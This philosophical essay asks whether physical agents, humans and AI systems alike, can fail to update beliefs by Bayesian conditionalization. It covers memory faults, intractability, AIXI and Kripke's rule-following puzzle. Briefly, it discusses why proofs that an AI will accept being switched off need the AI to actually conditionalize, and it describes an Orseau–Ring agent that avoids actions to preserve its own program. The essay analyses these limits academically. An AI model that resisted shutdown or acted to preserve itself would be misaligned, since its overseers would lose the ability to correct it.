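# Malfunction and physical realisation: why any physical agent may fail to update its beliefs as its rational model prescribes

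## What does a Bayesian model say an agent will do with evidence, and how could a physical agent fail to do it?

Bayesian models of rational belief describe an agent that has degrees of belief, revises them by one exact rule when it gets new evidence, and acts on the result. Philosophers, statisticians, economists and computer scientists use these models, sometimes as a standard for how one ought to reason and sometimes to predict what an agent will do. The agent in the model makes no errors, but physical agents reason with brains or computers, which can break, lose memory and compute wrongly. The problem of malfunction is what happens to the model's conclusions when the agent can fail in these ways.

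Sven Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* (2023) makes the point in a single footnote. Understanding exactly what the footnote claims requires some vocabulary.

### Credences and the rule for changing them

A credence is a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 to 1. Someone might have a credence of 0.99 that they will be alive next month and 0.6 that next month's lecture will go well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two core norms for credences. One is that credences held at the same moment must behave like probabilities. This means that none is negative, the credences in all the possibilities add up to 1, and the credence in a proposition is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true.

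The other norm, conditionalization, concerns change. After learning E, and nothing besides E, the agent's new credence in any proposition A should equal its old credence in A given E:

new p(A) = old p(A given E) = old p(A and E) / old p(E)

The formula applies only if the agent's old credence in E is above zero. To follow it, the agent sets its credence in every possibility that E rules out to zero, then scales up its credences in the rest by a common factor so that they add up to 1 again. The factor is the same for all of them because E is true in each and so gives no reason to favour one over another. If the agent thought one of them twice as likely as another before, it should still think so.

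The model also needs an evidence partition, which is a set of mutually exclusive and jointly exhaustive things the agent might learn. The agent will learn exactly one of them. Neth suggests thinking of the partition as a question, such as whether it is sunny or rainy outside, with one cell for each answer.

The last part of the model is how the agent chooses an action. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. An action's expected utility is the sum, over all possibilities, of the agent's credence in each possibility times the utility the action would bring in it. The rational model is an agent that conditionalizes on whatever it learns and then picks an action with the highest expected utility.

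### One alarm, two agents

Suppose an agent looks after a machine, one part of which is either faulty or sound. The agent's prior that the part is faulty, meaning its credence before it gets the evidence, is 0.01. An alarm on the part rings with probability 0.9 if the part is faulty and 0.09 if it is sound. The evidence partition has two cells, "the alarm rings" and "the alarm stays silent".

When the alarm rings, the two silent possibilities go to zero. That leaves 0.009 (faulty, with the alarm ringing) and 0.0891 (sound, with the alarm ringing), which add up to 0.0981. Dividing 0.009 by 0.0981 gives a posterior, the credence after the evidence, of about 0.09 that the part is faulty. The posterior is this low because a 9 percent chance of a false alarm, multiplied by a 99 percent credence that the part is sound, is much larger than a 90 percent chance of a true alarm multiplied by a 1 percent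 credence that the part is faulty. People often expect a much higher figure because the alarm is fairly good.

Now suppose that a memory cell fails, so the same agent loses its stored prior of 0.01 and falls back on 0.5. Everything else works, and its figures for how reliable the alarm is are intact.

| Possibility | Prior intact: before | Prior intact: after the alarm | Prior lost: before | Prior lost: after the alarm |
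|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, alarm rings | 0.009 | 0.092 | 0.45 | 0.909 |
| Faulty, alarm silent | 0.001 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Sound, alarm rings | 0.0891 | 0.908 | 0.045 | 0.091 |
| Sound, alarm silent | 0.9009 | 0 | 0.455 | 0 |

The damaged agent ends with a credence of about 0.91 that there is a fault. It has weighed the alarm correctly, since the ringing multiplies the odds of a fault by ten in both agents, from 1:99 to 10:99 in the healthy one and from 1:1 to 10:1 in the damaged one. Its credences add up to 1 before and after, and the agent could not tell from them alone that anything is wrong.

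The difference in credence can change what the agent does. Suppose replacing the part has a utility of −20 whatever its condition, while keeping the machine running has a utility of 0 if the part is sound and −100 if it is faulty. At the healthy agent's credence of 0.092, keeping the machine running has an expected utility of about −9.2, which is better than replacing the part. At the damaged agent's credence of 0.909, the expected utility is about −90.9, so the damaged agent stops the machine and replaces a part that is very probably sound. If the alarm had stayed silent, the damaged agent's credence would have been 0.099 and the healthy agent's 0.001. Both would have kept the machine running, so the damaged agent's behaviour would not have revealed the lost prior.

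It is not clear that the damaged agent has broken the rule. Rescorla (2016), in *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization*, discusses an agent who was certain one morning of having eaten granola for breakfast and a year later has no idea. Some philosophers count this as a violation, because conditionalizing can never lower a credence of 1. Rescorla disagrees. On his formulation, the rule applies only when the agent's credences change entirely because the agent becomes certain of the evidence. Forgetting is a different cause, so an agent who forgets can fail to conditionalize without violating the rule.

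In the alarm example, this separates two changes in credence. A bad memory cell moved the credence from 0.01 to 0.5, a change the rule doesn't cover. The alarm then moved it from 0.5 to 0.91, exactly as the rule requires. Rescorla's reading seems right about what the norm forbids, but the model's prediction was still wrong, since it gave 0.09 and the agent ended up at 0.91.

### The argument in the footnote

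Neth attaches the footnote to a remark about strokes. A person whose brain a stroke has damaged will likely not conditionalize; nobody should be certain of escaping such damage; so nobody should be certain of conditionalizing. The footnote adds that the possibility of malfunction extends to AI agents and "plausibly to any kind of agent which is physically realized", that is, any agent whose beliefs and updates a physical system carries out. Spelled out, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

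1. Updating is a physical process. For a credence to change, something in a brain or a computer has to go from one state to another.
2. Physical processes can go wrong: the state in which the process ends can differ from the one that the rule assigns.
3. So it is a contingent fact, true in some circumstances and false in others, that an agent conditionalizes on a given occasion.
4. Nothing in the first two steps depends on the physical system's being a brain. The conclusion therefore holds for artificial agents as it does for humans.

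Rescorla's account of updating as a causal transition between states of belief supports the first premise. Seeing a red cube or hearing a history teacher's testimony can cause such a transition. In Rescorla's examples, so can a bump on the head or a pill that leaves someone believing he is an architect. If a blow to the head can change credences, they are realised in something that a blow can affect.

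The second premise uses "can" in a weak sense. Neth claims that no physical or metaphysical necessity makes an agent conditionalize. This claim does not depend on how often agents fail, so a computer that made one error in a billion years would satisfy the premise as well as a drunk person would. This makes the argument hard to resist, but it also limits what anyone can conclude from it without evidence about failure rates.

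A defender of the model could reply that "agent" just means a thing that conditionalizes, so a machine with a bad memory cell is no longer the agent. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't remove the contingency, because whether the agent still exists when the alarm rings now depends on the memory cell. Neth's "plausibly" leaves a small gap, since he doesn't prove that the laws of nature rule out a physical system that never errs. He makes the case again in the main text of a later paper, *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025), which is about AI systems that humans want to be able to switch off. There he writes of both humans and machines that "many things can go wrong with our updating mechanisms".

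The expression p(A given E) does not by itself tell us what an agent will believe once it learns E, although it looks as if it does. Neth quotes two philosophers who warned against reading it that way. In work published in 1931, Frank Ramsey denied that a degree of belief in p given q is the degree to which the person would believe p on becoming certain of q, because learning q "might for psychological reasons profoundly alter his whole system of beliefs". Rescorla quotes Ramsey for an early statement of conditionalization as a norm, so Ramsey evidently saw no conflict between endorsing the rule and doubting that people will follow it. Ian Hacking made the formal point in 1967 that the symbol for a conditional probability "stands merely for the quotient of two probabilities".

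In the alarm example, the quotient is 0.009 divided by 0.0981. It describes the agent's credences before the alarm rings, whatever happens to the agent afterwards. Getting from the quotient to a future belief requires an extra assumption about how the agent works, which Neth's formalism does not make. It lets the agent's credences after learning E vary between possible states of the world, and requires only that the agent become certain of E. It therefore allows one state in which the alarm rings and the agent arrives at 0.09, and another in which the alarm rings and the agent arrives at 0.91.

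### Should, plans to, does, is certain to

Writers on this subject use the word "conditionalizes" loosely, and at least four claims hide behind it.

The claim that an agent *should* conditionalize is about rationality, and it is usually defended in two ways. Dutch book arguments are meant to show that an agent who changes its credences in some other way can be offered a set of bets, each acceptable to it when offered, that together guarantee a loss. Accuracy arguments are meant to show that conditionalizing gives the agent the credences it can expect to be closest to the truth. If these arguments succeed, the damaged agent in the example ought to have ended at 0.09, but they don't establish whether it would.

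The claim that an agent *plans to* conditionalize is about its present intentions. In *What is conditionalization and why should we do it?* (2019), Richard Pettigrew distinguishes a norm for how an agent actually updates from a norm for how it would endorse updating on each body of evidence it might receive, and asks which norm the standard arguments support. An agent can sincerely plan to do something and still fail. Neth gives the example of a runner who plans to finish a ten-kilometre race but thinks there is some chance of not finishing.

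The word "plan" can also mislead. Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, points out that most writers who speak of plans seem to use the word as a mathematical label, with no particular theory of planning behind it. In that sense a plan is just a table that pairs "alarm" with 0.092 and "silence" with 0.001. A breakdown can occur only in the process that looks up the entry and installs it as a belief, not in the table itself. Horowitz also distinguishes planning to conditionalize from being disposed to do so, and defends only the disposition.

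The claim that an agent *does* conditionalize is about what happens. We can settle it, if at all, by comparing the agent's credences before and after it receives the evidence.

An agent's certainty that it will conditionalize is a credence about its own future behaviour. Neth calls this certainty immodesty, and uses "modesty" for giving some positive credence to the possibility of not conditionalizing. Neither attitude determines what the agent will in fact do. An agent could always conditionalize without ever being certain that it will do so the next time, or it could be certain and then fail because of a fault to which it had given no credence.

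Even careful work can easily slide from one of these claims to another. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never leaves an agent foreseeably worse off, but the proof assumes that the agent is certain it will conditionalize. Neth notes that an economics text by Jean-Jacques Laffont introduces an equivalent result by remarking that the agent revises its expectations with Bayes's theorem, which sounds like a claim about what the agent does. The footnote about malfunction bears directly on the claim about what agents do, but doesn't affect the claim about what they should do. We need a further argument to get from the possibility that an agent may fail to what it ought to believe about itself.

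### Three ways to arrive at 0.91

An agent could arrive at a credence of 0.91 after the alarm in several ways. It may have lost the stored prior, as in the example. It may have had too little time or computing power to take the prior into account, and used a shortcut that ignores it. Or its designers may have deliberately built it to start every inquiry from an even split. Only the lost prior is a malfunction, a physical process failing to do what the standard for it requires. Neth likewise distinguishes computational limits from the general fact that updating mechanisms can go wrong, and treats both separately from decision theories that a designer might choose on purpose.

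The alarm example has four possibilities, but the number doubles with every further yes-or-no question, so thirty questions give about a billion possibilities and a hundred give about 10^30. Engineers compress such problems into Bayesian networks, diagrams that record which quantities depend directly on which. But as Neth reports, Gregory Cooper showed in 1990 that conditionalization in these networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in a large class that includes notoriously difficult ones such as the travelling salesperson problem. Later work found that approximating the answer is also NP-hard, and that no algorithm can compute it in general when the quantities are continuous.

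These results concern worst cases, and inference is easy in many networks. But they mean that a computer with no faults may still be unable to follow the rule. Computers also have limited precision. The exact posterior in the example is 10/109, whose decimal expansion never ends, so a computer that stores its credences as ordinary decimal or binary numbers has to round it.

Departures by design vary in degree. The mildest is Jeffrey's rule, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed for uncertain evidence and Rescorla sets out alongside the standard rule. Suppose the agent half-hears the alarm over the noise of the machine and ends up 0.8 confident that it rang. Jeffrey's rule averages the posteriors the agent would have had if it were certain of the alarm (0.092) or of silence (0.001), with weights 0.8 and 0.2, which gives about 0.07. When the agent is certain of what it heard, the rule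 reduces to ordinary conditionalization.

Ordinary conditionalization is rigid, meaning that learning E leaves every credence conditional on E unchanged. In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Stephen Yablo (2026) proposes a rule called active conditioning for cases where, in learning that E is true, an agent also changes its mind about what makes E true. Igor Douven argues that his rival rule, named after inference to the best explanation, brings an agent to the truth faster than conditionalization in some circumstances. An agent that runs on Douven's rule will regularly end up with credences that conditionalization would not give, but this would not be a malfunction.

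For his purpose in the earlier paper, Neth needs only that an agent might not conditionalize, whatever the cause, so he can list strokes, reason-impairing drugs, the gambler's fallacy and Douven's rule together. Anyone who wants to repair the agent needs to know the cause, because replacing the memory cell won't fix a shortage of computing power, and a faster processor will only bring an agent with a lost prior to 0.91 sooner. The cause is harder to identify in people. Psychologists since Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in the 1970s have found that people often neglect prior probabilities, much as the damaged agent does, but that finding alone could reflect a defect, a shortcut or a different way of reading the question.

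## What does the model leave out about the brain or computer that runs it?

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) responded to the complaint that machines, unlike people, never make mistakes. He thought it confused two kinds of mistake. A machine makes an error of functioning when a mechanical or electrical fault causes it to behave differently from how its designers intended. It makes an error of conclusion when its output means something false. A machine that generalises from past cases, as scientists do, will sometimes make errors of conclusion even when every part works.

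The alarm example shows that malfunctioning is different from making the wrong choice. After the alarm rings, the healthy agent keeps the machine running. In about nine cases out of a hundred the part is faulty, even though nothing inside the agent has failed. The damaged agent malfunctions in all hundred cases, but in those same nine it does the right thing by stopping the machine.

Turing remarks that philosophers like to ignore errors of functioning, and so they end up discussing "abstract machines", which are "mathematical fictions rather than physical objects" and by definition cannot make such errors. The Bayesian agent is an abstract machine in this sense. It never malfunctions because its inventors defined it that way, not because of anything they found in a brain or a computer.

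### From a function to a physical process

Conditionalization is a mathematical function, so it pairs each input with one output. In the alarm example, the input is 0.01, 0.9, 0.09 and the evidence "the alarm rings", and the output is 0.092.

A pairing takes no time or energy, but a computer that carries it out must store the three numbers until the alarm rings, which may take years. It must then detect the ringing, fetch the numbers, multiply and divide them, and write the answer where the part of the program that chooses actions will read it. Every step takes time and energy, and random disturbances such as heat or stray electrical charge can disrupt any of them. The formula for conditionalization leaves all of this out, which is also why it can apply to both brains and computers.

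The neuroscientist David Marr kept these matters apart by distinguishing three levels at which one can describe anything that processes information. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies these levels to AI systems. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves and the ideal solution. Marr's example was a cash register. Shoppers expect the same total whatever order their items are rung up in, and addition meets that expectation. For the alarm agent, the problem is how confident to be that there is a fault after the alarm sounds, and the ideal solution is 0.092.

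The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps the system uses to reach or approximate the solution. One agent might store a table of four credences, delete the two rows in which the alarm is silent, and rescale the rest. Another might store only the odds of a fault, 1:99, and multiply them by ten when the alarm rings. The implementation level covers the physical parts, such as the memory cells or neurons that hold the odds.

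The two algorithms give the same answer when everything works, so they are the same at the computational level, but they fail differently. If the cell holding the credence for "sound, alarm rings" fails and reads zero, the agent with the table becomes certain of a fault when the alarm rings, because the only credence left is the 0.009 for "faulty, alarm rings". Checking beforehand that its four credences added up to 1 would have caught the loss, since they added up to only 0.91. That check would not help the other agent if its 1:99 changed to 1:1, because a ratio has no required total.

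Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* presents an earlier version of the scheme, with four levels that it calls "nearly independent". This near-independence justifies studying the rule without studying the electronics. It fails when the system malfunctions, because a change in the hardware then changes which function the system computes.

Cognitive scientists also distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what an observer sees on a given occasion. Ku and colleagues use the distinction to warn against drawing strong conclusions from the mistakes of language models. In one experiment they describe, GPT-4, a model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 percent when the answer was 29, presumably because the number 30 is more common in text. GPT-4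 may have been able to count, but less reliably when the answer was a rarer number, or it may not really have been counting.

The damaged alarm agent seems a clearer case. It weighs the alarm correctly, so its competence seems intact and only its performance seems faulty. To check this, someone would have to restore the prior to 0.01 and see whether the agent then arrives at 0.092. Without such a test, a defender of the model could attribute every departure from it to faulty performance, and no behaviour would count against the claim that the agent's underlying competence is Bayesian.

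### What a perfect computer still could not do

Turing also criticised philosophers and mathematicians for assuming that a mind that takes in a fact takes in all its consequences at once. He called the assumption very useful but said that people too easily forget it is false. An agent that always conditionalizes must satisfy a version of this assumption, because one piece of evidence can bear on every credence the agent has.

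Gregory Cooper showed how demanding this is in 1990, when he proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that it is hard because these networks can encode satisfiability problems. A satisfiability problem is to determine whether any way of setting a list of true-or-false variables meets a list of constraints. No known method solves all such problems without the running time exploding as the number of variables grows, and most complexity theorists believe that none exists.

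Picture a machine with a hundred switches, each of which the agent thinks equally likely to be up or down. A lamp lights if the switches satisfy a list of safety rules, such as "switch 3 is up or switch 8 is down". The lamp also lights if someone has turned an override key, whatever the switches are doing, and the agent's credence that someone has turned it is 0.5. The agent now sees that the lamp is lit. If s is the share of switch settings that satisfy the rules, conditionalization gives:

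p(key turned given lamp lit) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5s) = 1 / (1 + s)

This is exactly 1 if no setting satisfies the rules, and less than 1 if at least one does. An agent that always got the number exactly right could therefore solve the satisfiability problem for any list of rules. A hundred switches have about 10^30 settings, and a computer trying a billion a second would need about forty trillion years to try them all. Cleverer methods are much faster on many lists of rules, but no known method is fast on all of them.

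A rough estimate of the posterior can be as hard to get as the exact value. When the agent's prior credence in the key is 0.5 and s is tiny, the posterior, 1/(1 + s), is so close to 1 that an approximation seems good enough. But if the prior is 2^−200, the posterior is 1 if no setting satisfies the rules and below one in 10^30 if even one does. An estimate within 0.4 of the right answer would then be enough to determine whether the rules can be satisfied.

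Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved the general result in 1993. As Huggins reports, they showed that it is NP-hard to approximate the right posterior to within a fixed distance, and also to within a fixed factor. A fast randomised method cannot succeed with high probability on every network either, unless problems that complexity theorists think are hard turn out to be easy.

*An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) shows that the hardness depends on extreme probabilities. According to Huggins, the paper's randomised algorithm can estimate the posterior to within a fixed factor in reasonable time if certain ratios are not too large for the size of the network. Each ratio compares the highest and lowest probabilities that a variable can have of taking a given value, depending on the variables that influence it. In the alarm example the largest ratio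 is 10, since the alarm rings with probability 0.9 or 0.09. In the switch machine the ratio is infinite, since the lamp is certain to light under some settings and certain to stay dark under others.

When a model includes continuous quantities, an agent may be unable to compute the credence it prescribes even with unlimited time. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010), in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, proved that no program can compute conditional probabilities for every model that a computer can represent. In one of their constructions, someone tosses a coin and then picks a number between 0 and 1, rational (a fraction such as 3/7) after heads and irrational after tails. The agent reads the number digit by digit. Given the whole number, the right credence in heads is 1 if it is rational and 0 if it is irrational. But every finite string of digits begins numbers of both kinds,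 so the agent can never read enough digits to tell which kind it has.

Their main theorem covers better-behaved models, where a small change in the observation changes the right credence only slightly. They built one whose conditional probabilities encode the halting problem, the question of which computer programs eventually stop. Since no program can answer that question in general, none can compute the conditional probabilities.

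This theorem probably matters less to real agents than Cooper's. Ackerman and colleagues also proved that conditioning is computable when the possibilities are discrete or when a measurement carries suitably smooth, independent random noise. Real instruments are noisy and real computers store finitely many digits, so most practical problems should fall under one of these cases, even though no single procedure works for every model.

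All these theorems are about abstract machines that never malfunction, so better hardware would not remove the limits. Perfect memory would not make the switch problem any easier. With a method that tries every setting, a computer twice as fast could handle only one more switch in the same time.

### Agents outside their worlds

In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, an abstract model of an artificial agent that seeks reward in an unknown environment. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing its observations. Each program starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits, so a 10-bit program gets about a thousand times the weight of a 20-bit one. After each observation, AIXI conditionalizes by discarding every program that would have produced something else and keeping the relative weights of the rest. It then takes the action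 with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer can run it exactly.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's view that mind and matter are separate. Nothing that happens in AIXI's world can overwrite its way of choosing actions. They compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating the player.

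In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call this player Alexei and contrast him with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Emmy is smaller than her world and made of the same kind of parts. Her size alone rules out textbook conditionalization. Alexei can hold every possible game in his head and cross off the ones that don't fit what he has observed, but Emmy can't store even one complete and correct description of her world. The true description is therefore not among her hypotheses, and she can't reach it by eliminating the others.

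AIXI would have a similar problem if its world contained a second AIXI. Its hypotheses include only environments that a program can at least approximate from below, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that an environment containing an AIXI is not one of them.

Emmy's physical parts also expose her to malfunction. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied this by moving AIXI-like agents into their worlds one piece at a time. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, they let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. In one environment, a certain action deletes the program for one step, after which the environment restores it. An agent whose only goal is to keep its program intact will eventually stop taking that action for good, so it will never find out whether the danger has passed.

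In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring let the environment alter the agent's memory but not its program. They ask whether an agent with infinite computing power could detect the tampering. Sometimes it could, because a record of an action that it would never have taken must be false. But the environment can alter the memory without leaving such a record. It lets the memory grow for a while, deletes the second half of the new part, changes the last remaining observation and lets the agent continue from there. Every action still in memory is one that the agent would have taken, so checking the actions never reveals the tampering, however often the environment repeats it. The damaged alarm agent could not detect its lost prior for much the same reason.

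Orseau and Ring also describe an environment that keeps resetting the agent's memory and gives a reward only when the agent's action differs from its second action. A deterministic agent always does the same thing given the same memory, so it earns nothing. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between two actions earns the reward about half the time. Always computing the single best action from memory is therefore a poor policy when the environment can alter that memory.

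In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) have the environment itself compute the agent. They point out that AIXI cannot, even in principle, predict changes to its own code or memory. This makes AIXI oddly immodest. It has no evidence that its updating is reliable, but no observation could make it doubt itself, because it has no hypothesis on which its updating fails. Orseau and Ring warn that an agent may take large risks if it doesn't recognise that something might alter its memory or computing device.

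Researchers have not settled on a replacement for AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter think well of a version called reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses include agents as powerful as itself, but it still assumes unlimited computing power. They doubt that Orseau and Ring's most fully embedded model makes enough assumptions to be a useful theory of intelligence.

### What the idealisation is good for

People who use the Bayesian model know that real agents fall short of it, and one defence is that the model states a norm. A failed memory cell doesn't refute conditionalization, just as a jammed key on a cash register doesn't refute arithmetic. The norm makes 0.092 the right answer and 0.91 the wrong one, and it gives engineers a standard for testing a system. The intractability results raise some difficulty for this defence, since it seems odd to criticise an agent for skipping a calculation that would take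 forty trillion years. But one can hold that 1/(1 + s) is the right credence in the switch example without blaming anyone for failing to work it out, so the defence succeeds when the model is used to judge beliefs and set targets.

Others say that real agents approximate the model. How much this helps depends on how large the errors can get. The alarm agent should replace the part only if its credence in a fault is above 0.2, the point at which replacing the part and keeping the machine running have the same expected utility. An agent whose credence is 0.15 instead of 0.092 still correctly keeps the machine running. If replacing the part had a utility of −10 instead of −20, the cut-off would be 0.1 and a small error could change the decision. But the two options would then be almost equally good, and the mistake would lower expected utility by only 0.8.

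The defence therefore works for a single decision when something keeps the error small. Rounding in one calculation meets this condition, because the designer knows how many digits the computer keeps. Faults have no such limit. If a computer stores 0.092 as a binary fraction, flipping the last digit makes almost no difference, while flipping the first turns it into 0.592.

Moving closer to the ideal can also make an agent worse. In *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, David Thorstad considers a buyer who compares cars by price and looks at safety only to break a tie. This buyer's preferences are coherent, but the method is a bad one because a tiny saving outweighs any difference in safety. A buyer who ignores price differences under $1,000 will usually choose better, but can have incoherent preferences. If the cheaper cars are less safe, this buyer will prefer a $19,000 car to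 an $18,600 one and the $18,600 car to a $17,800 one, but the $17,800 car to the $19,000 one. Thorstad argues that limited agents often face such tradeoffs, though not always. His example concerns coherent preferences, not updating, but it undermines the general assumption that an agent who cannot reach the ideal should get as near to it as possible.

A third defence is that agents behave *as if* they followed the model, whatever goes on inside them. Ku and colleagues argue that a Bayesian model can help explain a system that is only roughly Bayesian, because the system's departures from the model show what still needs explaining. When researchers asked GPT-4 for the probabilities of logically related events, its answers broke the rules of probability in much the same pattern as people's do, which researchers could see only by comparing the answers with those rules.

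The "as if" model can predict behaviour correctly most of the time and still fail when it matters. The alarm does not ring on about 90 percent of checks, and on those checks the damaged agent does exactly what the model predicts. The model would therefore be about 90 percent accurate across all checks, but all its failures would come when the alarm rang.

A guarantee about an agent's behaviour has to cover the occasions when the agent fails to update as its model prescribes. One such guarantee is the proof that, under certain assumptions, an AI system will always let people switch it off. The proof has to assume that the system will conditionalize, not just that it should, because agents can violate the norms that apply to them. Approximate conditionalization is not enough either. Neth points out that any non-zero probability of violating conditionalization leads to some situation in which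 maximising expected utility means rejecting free information.

A limit on how often updating fails could replace the missing premise, but the guarantee would then hold only with some probability, which would fall as the agent made more updates. If each update had an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing, an agent that made a million updates would have about a 63 percent chance of at least one failure.

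## When is a departure from the model a malfunction, and when is it a different rule?

An engineer who reads a credence of 0.91 off the alarm agent just after the alarm rings can't tell whether the agent is broken. It may have lost its prior of 0.01, or it may be working correctly and have started from 0.5. Waiting for a silent check doesn't help, because both agents then report 0.099. Once its memory cell has failed, the broken agent behaves exactly like the working one that started from 0.5, at least as far as that cell is concerned.

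### What more evidence would show

Asking for the agent's prior for another part is more useful. Suppose the agent also looks after a pump with a known fault rate of 2 percent. Its prior for the pump will also be 0.5 if its designers built it to start every inquiry from an even split, but still 0.02 if a single memory cell has failed. A prior of 0.02 doesn't prove that a cell has failed, though. The designers may have chosen 0.5 for the first part alone, perhaps because a fault in it could kill someone.

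A log of earlier readings would narrow down the explanations further. If the agent's credence was 0.01 on Monday and 0.5 on Tuesday, with no check in between, something other than evidence changed it. But the designers might have intended that too. Fault rates go out of date as a machine ages, so a cautious designer could have the agent discard its old figure once a year and start again from 0.5.

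Suppose the engineer now opens the casing and finds a dead memory cell. The cell has certainly failed, since its maker sold it to hold data. It is less clear whether the agent has failed, because its program may substitute 0.5 whenever the stored prior is unreadable. If so, the program ran as written, and 0.91 is the output its author chose for this situation.

This evidence concerns what the agent does, when it changed and what state its parts are in. To call 0.91 a malfunction, the engineer also has to know what the agent should have done, and would normally look that up in the design documents. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that no amount of information about the machine itself could replace those documents.

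### Kripke's argument about machines

Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) begins with a puzzle about people, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets out. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 now has to add 68 and 57. The answer seems to be 125. But another rule, quaddition, gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so every answer this person has ever given fits both rules. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about the person's past, if any, makes it true that they were adding all along. The sceptic sets aside slips and grants that the person remembers that past perfectly.

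One might answer that the person is disposed to say 125. Kripke discussed the same answer for machines in a long footnote in the book and in a 1984 lecture, which *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) reconstructs from a transcript. Burgess considers a machine that seems to multiply, and compares multiplication with "nultiplication", which gives the product for numbers below some N and zero otherwise. N is larger than the number of particles in the visible universe. Nobody will ever enter numbers that large, so the machine's record fits both functions.

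Looking at the machine's dispositions makes the problem harder. Multiplication has an answer for every pair of numbers, but a physical machine has limited storage, sometimes gives a wrong answer and eventually stops working. Its dispositions include these limits and failures. Taken at face value, they match a function that agrees with multiplication most of the time, differs from it wherever the machine would give a wrong answer, and has no value where the machine would break down.

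We can say that the machine multiplies only if we discount its slips as malfunctions. But a slip is a malfunction only if the machine should have given a different output, and to know that, we must already know which function it is meant to compute. Burgess explains that "is malfunctioning" expresses a relation between an object and a program, although it looks like it expresses a property of the object, as "is hot" does. For example, the damaged alarm agent is malfunctioning as an implementation of "start from 0.01" but working properly as an implementation of "start from 0.01 while the cell works and from 0.5 afterwards", even though its physics is the same under both descriptions.

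Kripke was arguing against functionalism. One version treats mental states as something like the states of a program that the brain runs. On that view, what an agent believes depends on which program it is running. If the physical facts don't determine which program that is, they don't determine the agent's credences either.

### Where the standard could come from

For a manufactured object, the usual answer is the designer's intention. On this view, the alarm agent should start from 0.01 because the people who built it meant it to. Burgess suggests that we overlook the problem with machines because we know that people designed them for a purpose, whereas a machine that "just fell from the sky" would have no such history. This answer has two weaknesses. Kripke's sceptic can ask what makes it true that the designer meant multiplication, which brings back the original puzzle about people. The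 answer also doesn't work for the human brain, which nobody designed, unless a god did, and then we would still need to know what the god intended.

Biologists and philosophers of biology often appeal to natural selection instead. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) quotes Karen Neander's version, in which a biological part malfunctions when it cannot do "what it was selected for". Burgess rejects this use of evolution. Animals that circulate their blood efficiently tend to survive, so a Darwinian can say that hearts do pump blood, but not that pumping blood is what they are for.

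A defender of selected functions could drop the talk of purpose and use the organ's history as the standard. Much stroke damage would then count as malfunction, but the standard is not precise enough to single out conditionalization. Selection could act only on the situations our ancestors faced, and any rule that produced the same behaviour in those situations would have served them equally well. If neglecting prior probabilities was a shortcut that saved effort and usually worked, a person who neglects them today may be working as selection shaped them.

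Another reply is that the machine multiplies because it would give the product under ideal conditions, where nothing goes wrong. This is circular, since "nothing goes wrong" means that the machine does what it should. An engineer could try to avoid the circle by listing the conditions in purely physical terms, such as a temperature range, a steady voltage and no stray radiation. But the engineer would choose those conditions because the machine computes the intended function under them. Someone who thought the machine should compute a different function could choose different conditions.

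Limited storage also remains a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* considers and rejects the idea that the ideal conditions could include enough cognitive capacity for a person to answer any sum. The difficulty for a machine is that its memory could be extended in many ways. One extension would make it a multiplier for all numbers, and another would make it a nultiplier.

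Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that the standard account of how a physical system computes a function can avoid Kripke's criticisms without circularity. If Stabler is right, physical facts can determine which function a machine computes, but we would still need some other basis for deciding which function it ought to compute.

One could also choose the simplest function that fits the machine's behaviour, which would favour multiplication over nultiplication. Kripke replied that nobody has worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and that a human measure would itself need interpreting. Followers of the philosopher David Lewis appeal instead to divisions that exist in nature independently of what humans think. Burgess compares these divisions to the planes along which a crystal splits, and finds the view unbelievable.

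Even with an agreed measure of simplicity, choosing the simplest rule wrongly counts the alarm agent as working correctly. If we observe the agent only after the cell has failed, the simplest rule that fits its behaviour is "start from 0.5", and the agent follows that rule perfectly.

For machines, the designer's intention seems the best of these standards. It doesn't answer the sceptic, but an engineer doesn't need an answer to deal with a dead memory cell. Brains are harder to judge, because the only comparable standard is their history of selection, which was never precise enough to pick out one rule for updating beliefs.

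### Bad cells, bad programs and bad specifications

Philosophers of computing call these failures miscomputation, which roughly means that a system computes, but does so wrongly. In *The Importance of Miscomputation*, Piccinini says he believes he was the first to raise the issue in philosophy. He sees a connection to Kripke's problem, but when a reader asked how the two differ, he replied that Kripke was talking about people following rules, while miscomputation concerns brains and computers. Kripke's footnote and lecture suggest that this contrast is too sharp.

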